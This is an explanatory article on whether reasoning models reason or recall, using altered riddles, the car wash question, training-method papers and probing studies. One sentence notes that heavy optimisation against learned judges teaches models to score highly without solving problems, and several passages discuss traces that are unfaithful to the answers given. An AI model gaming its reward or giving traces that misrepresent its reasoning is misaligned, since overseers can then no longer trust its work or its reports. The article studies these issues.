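# Do "thinking" language models reason or match patterns? The evidence from adversarial riddles

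## What thinking models and adversarial riddles are

A thinking model is a language model that writes a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives these examples: OpenAI's o1, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the Qwen team's QwQ and DeepSeek's R1. Other papers use the terms "reasoning model" or "large reasoning model" for the same thing. The intermediate text is called the trace, and the reply that follows it is called the final answer.

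An adversarial riddle is a short question, easy once read correctly, that someone wrote or chose because it leads models to a wrong answer. Many are old riddles with a few words changed so that the well-known answer is no longer right. Testers hope these riddles can show whether thinking models reason, because a model that works the question out should give the new answer, while one that reproduces a stored answer should give the old one. How well this works depends a good deal on how the models run and how testers choose their questions.

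### From question to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model never erases what it has written, and all of it is part of the input for every later token.

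This has a useful consequence, which researchers came upon in 2022. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts how models gave better answers to simple logic and maths problems when a user showed them worked examples, or just asked them to "think step by step". Thinking models, starting with o1 in 2024, write such steps unprompted because their developers trained them to. The machinery is otherwise the same. The trace comes out token by token and stays in the input, and the model then writes its final answer with both the question and the trace in front of it. If $x$ is the question, $z$ a trace and $y$ a final answer, the chance of getting answer $y$ is

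$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

where the sum runs over every trace the model might write. A single run draws one trace and then one answer. Nothing in the formula obliges the answer to depend much on the trace: $p(y \mid x, z)$ could be almost the same for every $z$, and the trace would then be decoration. Only experiments can settle how much it matters.

### Training on answers a program can check

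DeepSeek published its training method in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company took an ordinary language model and gave it problems whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a definite result or a coding task with test cases. A template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs. An output earned one reward for a correct final answer and another, with equal weight, for following the format. The training algorithm then compared each output's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

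$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose that all 16 outputs follow the format and four reach the right answer. Each of those four gets an advantage $A_i$ of about 1.7, and each of the other twelve gets about −0.6. The update makes the text of the four more probable and the text of the twelve less probable, with limits on how much the model can change at once. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this general approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and notes that it doesn't need the human feedback that an earlier method relied on.

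The reward depends only on the final answer and the tags, so a trace full of mistakes gets the same reward as a sound proof if it ends in the right number. DeepSeek chose this design because it hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. It also avoided learned judges in this part of the training, because heavy optimisation teaches models to get high scores from such judges without solving the problem. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces also grew longer, though length was not rewarded, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them.

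That first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote traces that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the company started from thousands of examples of conversational thinking and added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly lowered accuracy. So R1's traces are readable partly because DeepSeek chose to make them so. But the habit of writing "wait" and starting over had already appeared in R1-Zero, before DeepSeek supplied those examples.

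*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović and Patel, 2025) found that R1 has a "sweet spot" for the amount of thinking, past which more thinking can make its performance worse. It also found that the model tends to keep returning to formulations of the problem that it has already explored.

### What users see of the trace

Developers differ in how much of the trace they show users. DeepSeek's guide for programmers, *Thinking Mode*, describes an interface that returns the whole trace with the final answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens before answering, and users can request a summary of these tokens but not the tokens themselves. OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss models are an exception, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how people who host these models can pass on the raw trace.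 Google also provides summaries on request, according to its *Gemini thinking*.

Anthropic also withholds the raw trace, and no setting makes it available, according to the late November 2026 version of its *Thinking*. The user gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the newer Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and the Claude 4 models switched to summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. So a passage of "Claude's reasoning" in a study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the trace itself, but in a study of the later models it is usually another model's paraphrase, which may leave out the hesitation or mistake a researcher was looking for.

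The trend is towards showing less of the models' "thinking". In November 2026 OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented protecting exact traces as a matter of cyber safety. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the performance of Astra, then a forthcoming OpenAI model, would also make less of its "thinking" visible.

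Researchers can easily be wrong about whether a model wrote a trace at all. They mostly use these models through a programming interface, or API, where the default differs from model to model. Thinking is off by default for Claude Opus 4.6 but on for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's current models, so a paper that tests all three at "default settings" mixes results with thinking on and off. Even with thinking on, a model may not write a trace, because what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking lets the model skip it when a request is simple, as a two-line riddle appears to be. Comparing results with thinking on and off is also getting harder. Users cannot switch thinking off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google warns that the "minimal" setting on some of its smaller models makes thinking unlikely but does not rule it out.

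### Kinds of adversarial riddle

One old puzzle illustrates three of the four kinds. A farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of the three. If he leaves them together, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. The well-known solution takes seven crossings and begins with taking the goat across.

An **altered riddle** changes a few words of a well-known riddle so that the usual answer no longer works. For example, in an altered version of the river-crossing riddle, the wolf eats both goats and cabbages, and the goat no longer eats cabbage. The farmer now has to take the wolf across first, because the usual first move of taking the goat would leave the wolf alone with the cabbage.

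A **riddle with its trick removed** leaves out the condition that made the original puzzle hard. For example, a farmer wants to cross a river with one goat, in a boat that holds them both. He can take the goat across in one trip. An answer with several crossings is a solution to the original puzzle.

A **question with no solution** keeps the form of a familiar riddle but asks for something impossible. If the wolf in the river-crossing riddle eats both the goat and the cabbage, and the goat still eats the cabbage, then no two of them can be left together. Whichever one the farmer takes across first, he leaves an unsafe pair behind, so the correct answer is that the crossing can't be done.

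The fourth kind, the **hidden-requirement riddle**, need not resemble any famous puzzle. Its correct answer depends on a condition that the question leaves out because everybody is supposed to know it. The best-known example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away, and the unstated condition is that the car has to be there. The short distance is a surface cue, a feature of the wording that goes with one answer (walk) in most similar questions but doesn't determine the answer to this one. Unlike the river puzzles, which include everything the solver needs, this kind requires the solver to supply a missing fact, so a wrong answer may come from failing to use that fact rather than from relying on a memorised solution.

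### The human parallel

People make this kind of mistake too, and psychologists studied it long before language models existed. The standard demonstration is the water-jar experiment that Abraham Luchins published in 1942. Participants have three jars of known size and must measure out a given amount of water. *Mind the Trap*, a later study of mindfulness and mental rigidity, used a set of similar problems. In one of them, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice. The same formula, B − A − 2C, solves ten problems in a row.

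The next problem has jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a goal of 18. The practised formula works, but so does adding 15 and 3. Luchins found that most people who had done the practice problems kept to the long method, while nearly everyone in a control group that hadn't practised used the short one. A harder problem has jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a goal of 6. The formula gives 9, which is wrong, and the solution is 14 − 8. When Luchins put a class of schoolchildren under time pressure, only three of 98 solved a problem of this type.

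This is called the Einstellung effect, from a German word for attitude. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* describes the underlying mental set as one in which earlier experience with similar problems triggers a familiar but unsuitable solution and keeps others from coming to mind. An altered riddle is like the 14, 39, 8 problem, where habit gives a wrong answer and not just a slow one. The 95 children who failed that problem could presumably subtract 8 from 14. Likewise, a model's wrong answer to an altered riddle does not by itself show that the model lacks the ability to solve it.

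However, the parallel is imperfect. Luchins created the habit in a few minutes of practice and had a control group without it, so he could attribute the blindness to the practice. A model's equivalent of practice is its training text, and testers have no copy of the model trained without the wolf-and-goat puzzle. The nearest substitute is an unfamiliar puzzle with the same logic.

### One run proves little

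Because the software draws each token at random from a distribution, the same model can answer the same riddle correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. Answers from a thinking model have more room to vary, since an early difference in the trace can change thousands of later tokens. Testers sometimes reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely to be drawn. This is not always possible. DeepSeek accepts a temperature value in thinking mode, but the value has no effect.

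The AIME results in *DeepSeek-R1* indicate the size of the effect. The model averaged 77.9% on single answers. When DeepSeek had it answer each problem repeatedly and counted only the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7%. Voting could change the score only because runs on the same problem sometimes ended in different answers.

A model that answers a riddle correctly in seven runs out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 90% (95% confidence interval). A single run is much weaker evidence, and a published one may be weaker still, because people tend to share the funny failures. If a model answers a riddle correctly nine times in ten and twenty people try it once each, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer to post.

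### Items chosen because models fail them

People choose adversarial riddles because models got them wrong in testing or seemed likely to. The riddles are not a sample of the questions people ask, so a model's failure rate on them doesn't show how often it fails on ordinary questions. A model that fails 60% of the riddles might fail 1% of ordinary questions or 20% of them.

Selecting questions that a model failed can also make it look worse than it is, because its answers vary between runs. Suppose a model gets any question wrong 5% of the time by chance. A tester asks it 1,000 questions once, collects the 50 or so failures and publishes them as a set on which the model scored zero. The model would miss only two or three of them on a second run. Real collections contain some questions that a model fails nearly every time and some that it failed once by chance, and it takes repeated runs to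 tell them apart.

Comparisons within a selected set are safer, since both sides face the same questions, but the selection can still bias them. If a tester kept the riddles that one model failed, that model will look worse next to a rival than it should. Similarly, if the riddles were chosen because a model failed them with thinking off, turning thinking on will seem to help, because the model would have solved some of them on a second try even without thinking.

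## The competing accounts and what each predicts

A correct answer does not show how it was reached. One child may write 56 for 7 × 8 from memory and another by adding up eights. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, made this point about intelligent behaviour in general in *Human Problem Solving* (1972). Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *The Riddle Riddle*, arguing that correct output proves that a system can reach the answer but is only the first step towards understanding how.

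In *emergent reasoning*, Zhong (2026) describes how he and his students trained small models on sums with two operations, written as a question, a middle step and a result. An example might be 23 × 49 + 5, then 60 + 5, then 65. (The arithmetic wraps round at 97, so 23 × 49 becomes 60.) A model can score 100% by working from the middle step, by working from the question and ignoring the middle step, or by using both. To find out which the models were doing, they changed the numbers in the middle step and checked whether the result changed too. It usually did in models trained on error-free examples. When the middle steps in the training examples contained enough errors, the models' results stopped depending on the middle steps.

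Adversarial riddles are a cruder test of the same kind, because the tester changes the question rather than an intermediate step. Researchers have offered four accounts of how models produce answers. Models may recall answers or follow surface cues, apply general procedures, do both in proportions that vary by question, or have the knowledge they need but fail to use it. A fifth position is that the distinction between reasoning and pattern matching is too poorly defined to test.

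### Recall and the pull of likely text

The recall account starts from how developers train language models, which is to predict the next word of internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that this task shapes a model's abilities much as the pressures on an animal shape its abilities. Clark's nutcracker, which buries thousands of seeds a year and finds them months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on buried food. McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. They also predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

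"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, neither of which is a thinking model, on eleven tasks. One was decoding a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first four words of that answer have the right number of letters, so the model seems to have used some of the encoded text and filled in the rest with plausible English. Over the whole cipher test, GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

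The measured pull toward likely answers is therefore broader than recall of a stored answer, since the apocalypse sentence was not a stored solution to that cipher. For altered riddles the difference hardly matters, because the well-known answer is both stored and likely, and either mechanism would produce it.

A year later the same team tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, which always writes a trace. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. They suspected that the tests had become too easy to show it, so they made some harder. When they asked o1 to sort lists in which every word began with "i", for example, the gap returned, and o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Even on the original tests, o1 did better when the answer was a likely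 one. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write longer traces for unlikely answers.

This is the most relevant evidence for the recall account because it comes from a thinking model, o1. It also shows how much thinking can weaken the effect. But o1 is now old, and researchers on both sides told Quanta Magazine that failures found in some models, especially smaller open ones, may not carry over to the newest systems.

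Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University goes further than McCoy and colleagues. He told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis is that thinking models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the trace is like mumbling to jog your memory. Its words add material to the input that makes a good answer more likely to come next, and they need not describe any steps the model took. Kambhampati argues that, given how these models are trained, describing the steps to a solution before giving it is much harder than guessing the solution. He accepts that the models get impressive results but attributes most of their progress to a growing stock of examples and clever reward signals.

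The word "approximate" makes Kambhampati's hypothesis hard to test. A model that prints a stored solution to the wolf-and-goat puzzle is clearly retrieving it. But a model that retrieves a way of solving crossing puzzles and fits it to new animals is doing what opponents of the recall account call applying a procedure. Tests can count against the hypothesis only once it limits how far the retrieved text can differ from the case at hand.

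### Procedures learned from many documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated which training documents had affected each answer from two models made by the company Cohere. The models had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The direct way to find out would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare. That would cost far too much, so they estimated the effect with an influence function:

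$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(x, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L(x,\theta)$ for its prediction error on document $x$, and $f$ for its prediction error on the answer under study. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would change that error fastest. The matrix $H$ corrects for how sharply the overall training error curves around the final parameters. Roughly, a document has a large influence if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more or less likely.

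Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents in this way against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The answers to factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answers to reasoning questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7, appeared twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, even though the count included answers that had to be pieced together from separate documents. The sample did contain relevant answers, as the researchers found worked steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in less influential documents.

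The highly ranked documents often showed a method. Some questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. With the larger model, the top 100 documents for each of these included code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope. A document tended to have a similar influence on all the slope questions, even though they used different numbers. Questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show this pattern.

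This is good evidence that models can use a method without looking up the answer, but the finding is narrow. The influence scores matched within a type of problem but mostly not between types, so the procedure is "general" in the sense that it works for other numbers. The sample was also a small part of the training text. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might depend on rare documents that the sample missed, though they think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They chose tasks that the models solved at least 80% of the time, so they didn't study failures. The models were told to think step by step but were not thinking models. No famous wrong answer competed with the right one, as happens in an altered riddle. Ruis and colleagues accept that models may retrieve answers that appear often enough in training.

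Later work gives the account some further support. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that training on sequences generated by simple algorithms improved particular reasoning abilities. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a short period of such training before the usual text, code or mathematics makes the later training work better. So models can acquire useful procedures separately from facts about the world.

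*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training thinking models by rewarding correct final answers also encourages correct reasoning. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts this kind of training encourages faithful traces, which report what led to the answer. Both could be right, because a trace can contain a valid argument that had nothing to do with the model's answer.

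### Models trained on a world of letters

Commercial models are trained on so much text that nobody can know exactly what is new to them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on strings of letters. They used two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. For each question, the model had to apply two operations in a row and write the intermediate string before the result.

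The models were right 100% of the time on pairs of operations they had practised, but got 0.01% completely right on a new pair made from familiar operations. Some models had practised every pair except letter replacement done twice. When asked for that pair, they wrote the correct intermediate string every time but almost never the correct result, because they followed the most similar pair they had practised. Given APPLE, for example, they would write NCCYR and then move the N to the end, when replacing the letters again would give APPLE.

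Other models had been trained on the two operations in only one order. When asked for the reverse order, they always wrote the wrong intermediate string but the right final answer, because both orders give the same result. Either the trace or the final answer can therefore be wrong while the other is correct.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that what looks like reasoning can be a "mirage" produced by patterns in the training data. They support this with a theorem that limits a model's error on new questions:

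$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on test questions, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on $n$ training examples, and $B$ is the largest possible error on one question. $\Delta$ measures how far the test questions differ from the training questions, from 0 to 1, and the bound holds with probability $1 - \delta$. The bound is only an upper limit, and once $\Delta$ reaches one half it is at least $B$, which no error can exceed. A single question that never appeared in training has a $\Delta$ of about 1, whether it is a riddle or a plain sum with unusual numbers. So the theorem is consistent with failure on new questions but gives no reason to expect it, and the case for the mirage depends on the experiments.

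In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke makes three objections to those experiments. He argues that applying a fixed list of operations is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon one. A thinking model writes "wait" and changes direction, which the letter models could not do. He also objects that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to tell us much about large ones, and that the paper doesn't compare models with people.

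The objection about size is now weaker. The later version of the paper includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and finds similar trends in existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters that were trained further on the letter tasks. The objection about changing direction still applies, and it matters for riddles because a model may begin with the well-known answer and then revise it to account for the altered word.

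The letter models were also trained on only three pairs of operations, so they could do perfectly by treating each pair as a single unit, without learning the operations separately. Zhao and colleagues found that adding examples of the new pair, about 15 in every 100,000, quickly fixed the failure. They take this as a sign that the model needs training on similar patterns, but it could equally mean that the model already had most of what it needed.

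Theoretical work explains when the steps should carry over to new problems. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) defines a model's error after a given number of reasoning steps on test questions that may have no overlap with the training questions. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) considers a model that applies the same learned step repeatedly. Such a model can solve an entirely new problem if each step resembles steps seen in training. One term in its error then grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T/n}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of training examples for each type of step, so four times as many steps only doubles this term. The letter models apparently had not learned reusable steps. The dispute is therefore about whether large models learn such steps from ordinary text, which a toy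 experiment can't settle.

### Memorising and reasoning in the same model

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang et al., 2024) found evidence of both reasoning and pattern matching in one model. It used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". Ann must be the knight and Bob the knave. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave", Ann must be the knave and Bob the knight. A program can make any number of such changes and compute the new answers.

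They trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, neither of them a thinking model, on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. Then they measured memorisation by the share of puzzles that a model solved in the original form but not after a small change:

$$\text{LiMem} = \frac{\text{solved} - \text{solved before and after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

The memorisation score was around 50% on the eight-person training puzzles. Some of that could be luck, since a model that solves every puzzle, changed or not, with an independent chance of one half would score 25% without memorising anything. But this kind of luck can't push the score above that, and scores were generally higher on the training puzzles than on new ones. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models may simply treat knights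 as truthful regardless of the puzzle's rules, which is very close to what happens in an altered riddle.

Yet the same training made the models better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with the answers but no worked steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before, an improvement that memorised answers could not have produced. When every answer in the training set contained mistakes, Llama3-8B still improved, presumably because parts of each answer were right, but GPT-4o-mini did not.

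The results suggest that a model can get better at memorising and reasoning at the same time. But this mixed account fits almost any result unless someone can predict which questions a model will answer by reasoning and which from memory. Xie and colleagues tried to predict this by labelling each solved puzzle as "reasoning" if the model also solved the changed version and as "memorisation" if it did not, then training simple classifiers to tell the two apart. For the version of GPT-4o-mini trained on worked steps, the best text-based classifier ranked a pair of puzzles, one of each kind, correctly about 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the version trained without worked steps, the figure was about 63%.

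Zhong hypothesizes that clean worked steps in the training data may turn a pattern-matching model into one whose answers depend on its steps. He has tested this only on his small arithmetic models.

### Knowledge that goes unused

A model might also have all the information a question requires and still answer wrongly, as the schoolchildren did in Luchins's water-jar experiment. For example, it might recommend walking to the car wash even though it answers, when asked directly, that the car has to be there.

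People offer this account more often to explain particular failures than as a general theory. Fascendini and colleagues come close to it when they distinguish knowing how to use a strategy from knowing when to use it. They mention that children often over-apply a new strategy before they learn when to use it.

Models' internal activity also provides suggestive evidence. Xie and colleagues gave Llama3-8B 200 true and 200 false statements about each of several sets of puzzles, recorded its internal activity, and fitted a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Once the model had been trained on the puzzles, the classifier was almost perfect in the middle layers, although the model still failed many slightly changed puzzles. However, the researchers tested the classifier on the same statements they had used to fit it, which makes a high score easier to get. The score was much lower for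 the model before training, so the information that separates true statements from false ones does seem to come from training. This result doesn't establish whether the model uses that information when it answers.

This account can overlap with the recall account, because the relevant knowledge goes unused if a stored answer comes out first. The two accounts differ in how much a reminder should help. Pointing out the changed word or the missing fact should be enough if the model has the knowledge and merely fails to apply it, but should help much less if the model has only the stored answer.

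### Whether the contrast makes sense

Goedecke thinks whether models "really" reason is the least interesting question about them. People also rely on templates, include irrelevant details, overthink easy problems and give up on hard ones. Experts who reason well in their own field often do badly outside it. If these habits show that a model isn't reasoning, they also show that people aren't. He adds that philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of ideal reasoning, and that the introduction to a machine-learning paper can't settle one.

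A related objection is that following familiar patterns is itself rational. Nearly every question that looks like a riddle has a trick, so it is sensible to expect one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, whatever this behavior is called, the models still don't check whether the question in front of them needs a trick. They also found that people and models erred in opposite directions, which counts against the idea that the two fail alike, though all the models were tested with thinking turned off.

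Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not one calls that reasoning. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explained that the process matters even if the answers are right, because people want right answers for the right reasons so that they can trust the system. With riddles, one can test whether the answer changes when the relevant condition changes and stays the same when an irrelevant one does, without using the word "reasoning". Goedecke's objection is a good reason to be careful about concluding that models don't "really" reason, but the tests are still worth running.

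### What the accounts predict

The objection about definitions concerns what to call the results, so it leads to no separate prediction about models and is compatible with any failure rate. The accompanying claim that people make the same mistakes can be tested, but only by comparing models with people.

The other accounts make different predictions, although none of their supporters has set them all out in this form. Altered riddles best distinguish recalling an answer from applying a procedure when the tester also poses an unfamiliar puzzle with the same logic. A model that applies a procedure should do about equally well on both, while one that recalls answers should do worse on the altered riddle. In a paired test, the tester poses two nearly identical questions with different correct answers and checks whether the model's answer changes.

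Comparisons with thinking on and off are less decisive. Kambhampati's version of the recall account allows thinking to help, since the extra text may help the model recall better material, and o1's results fit that. A gain from thinking would therefore favour the procedure account only if thinking also stopped the fame of the original riddle from affecting performance.

| Account | Altered riddles | Paired tests | Thinking on against off | Traces |
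|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and surface cues | The old answer, more often when the original is famous | The same answer to both questions | Some gain, but famous originals still cause more errors | The old solution, or plausible text with little connection to the answer |
| General procedures | The new answer, about as often as on an unfamiliar puzzle with the same logic | The answer changes with the condition | A clear gain when the question takes several steps | Steps that use the changed condition; errors are slips in the working |
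| Both, varying by question | More old answers when the original is famous and the new solution is hard to work out | The answer changes for some pairs and not others | A large gain on some riddles and none on others | Some repeat the old solution, some start with it and correct it |
| Unused knowledge | The old answer, until a reminder points to the change | The same answer to both, although the model can state the condition when asked | A gain when the trace brings up the missing fact | The fact is absent, or appears and plays no part in the answer |

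## Informal riddle tests and what they can show

Most of the riddles people cite in this dispute come from social media, blogs and company websites. Some of the tests are better than others, but the people who posted the riddles rarely tested them in a way that could distinguish between the explanations above. The riddles still revealed failures that few people would have thought to check for.

### The car wash question

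In mid-February 2026 a Mastodon user posted the car wash question, which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. The post had four images attached and invited readers to guess what the models had answered. It spread widely, but the question was already circulating. Punto Informatico's *Chatbot in crisi* reproduces an X post from 13 February whose author tried the question on four chatbots and said it wasn't his idea. *The Car Wash Test*, by a blogger who looked for the originator, points to a Reddit thread that asked only whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres from home. That version doesn't mention washing a car, so walking is the right answer for someone who works there or wants to check the queue.

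The largest informal test came from Opper, a startup that sells access to many companies' models through one interface. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that Opper asked 53 models the 50-metre version. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a field for its reasoning. On the first run, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five were right all ten times: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were never right.

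Repeating the test ten times barely changed the overall score, although Wunderlich writes that the results got worse. The models gave 106 correct answers out of 530, or 20%, against 21% on the single run. The repetition mainly corrected misleading first results for individual models. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time but wrong in all ten later runs, while GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time but right in six of the ten. Even ten runs are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. A model that gets all ten right could have a true success rate as low as 69%, and one that gets all ten wrong could have a rate as high as 31% (95% confidence intervals).

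The replies are more informative than the scores. When Sonar and its larger sibling Sonar Pro chose "drive", they argued that walking burns calories, that producing food takes energy, and that driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. In its ten later runs, Sonar made much the same argument but concluded that the user should walk. The forced choice had given Sonar a point for "drive" even though its reasoning had nothing to do with where the car was. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, but still chose "walk". The unused-knowledge account would predict this mistake, although a single reply can't show how often it happens.

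Opper has a commercial interest in the subject. Wunderlich's article recommends giving models more context, which Opper's product does. But Opper published the data from every run, so others can check the counts.

### Ten thousand people and two buttons

Many people objected that humans would fail the question too. Opper therefore had a company called Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question, with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs.

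With so many people, sampling error is under one percentage point. It is much less clear why 28.5% chose "walk". Some may have misread the question, and others may have pressed a button without reading it. If random clicking explained all the "walk" answers, and random clickers chose each button equally often, 57% of participants must have been clicking at random. That seems high, so some people probably did think walking was the right answer. Opper didn't ask for reasons, so we can't tell how many.

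Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, with seven out of ten, is about as reliable as the average person. But GPT-5's score comes from running one model repeatedly, while the human figure comes from asking many people once each. The survey therefore doesn't measure how consistent each person is. Perhaps 71.5% of people would say "drive" every time and the others would say "walk" every time. The survey does undermine Wunderlich's claim that "any human" instinctively knows the answer, at least when people answer quickly on a screen.

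### Whether the models were thinking

Opper used each provider's default settings, which leave thinking on for some models and off for others, and Wunderlich's article doesn't list which models produced a reasoning trace. Thinking is off by default for Claude Opus 4.6, so it probably got its perfect score without a trace. The reasoning field could have acted as a short substitute, but only if the model filled it in before choosing.

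One forum user tried the question on several models with thinking on. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had failed all ten of Opper's runs, answered correctly with reasoning set to medium. GPT-5.2 told the user to walk even with reasoning set to high.

Thinking may explain why Sonnet 4.5 succeeded for the forum user but not in Opper's test. Opper's zero was probably not bad luck, because Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, also got no correct answers from the same model in 20 trials of a 100-metre version. But the comparison can't establish that thinking made the difference, because the forum user reported only one answer and Opper's format differed from an ordinary chat in more than the thinking setting. The GPT-5.2 answer shows that thinking does not guarantee success, but thinking could still have helped, since a model whose success rate rose from 0% to 60% with thinking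 would still fail four times in ten.

The same user then told GPT-5.2, this time with reasoning set to medium, that the car was at home, and it said to drive. This fits the unused-knowledge account, which predicts that a reminder is enough. However, the user suspected that the model had first assumed the car was already at the car wash. If so, the extra sentence corrected a misreading rather than reminding the model of a fact it had failed to use.

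Opper's figures include some closer comparisons. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times in ten and the non-reasoning version was never right, a difference that chance alone would produce in less than one in a thousand such comparisons. But Kimi K2 Thinking gave only two correct answers, against none for Kimi K2 Instruct, and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro gave none, against four for Sonar Pro. The models in each pair are separate products and may differ in more than whether they reason.

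In consumer apps, a user can often switch thinking on and off for what is nominally the same model. Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, tried both settings on 3 May 2026 with a version of the riddle in which the car is dirty and the car wash is 100 feet away. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with thinking off, and only GPT-5.4 failed with it on. Each result comes from one run, so this is weaker evidence for thinking than it looks. The four wrong answers with thinking off were identical word for word, which Horrocks takes as a sign of a shared response path in the app. If he is right, they count as a single failure.

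In its automatic mode, where the software sets the amount of thinking, Grok 4.3 failed after two seconds of thinking. It passed in its "Expert" mode after 23 seconds. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in every mode, including the one called "Thinking".

### Famous riddles with a few words changed

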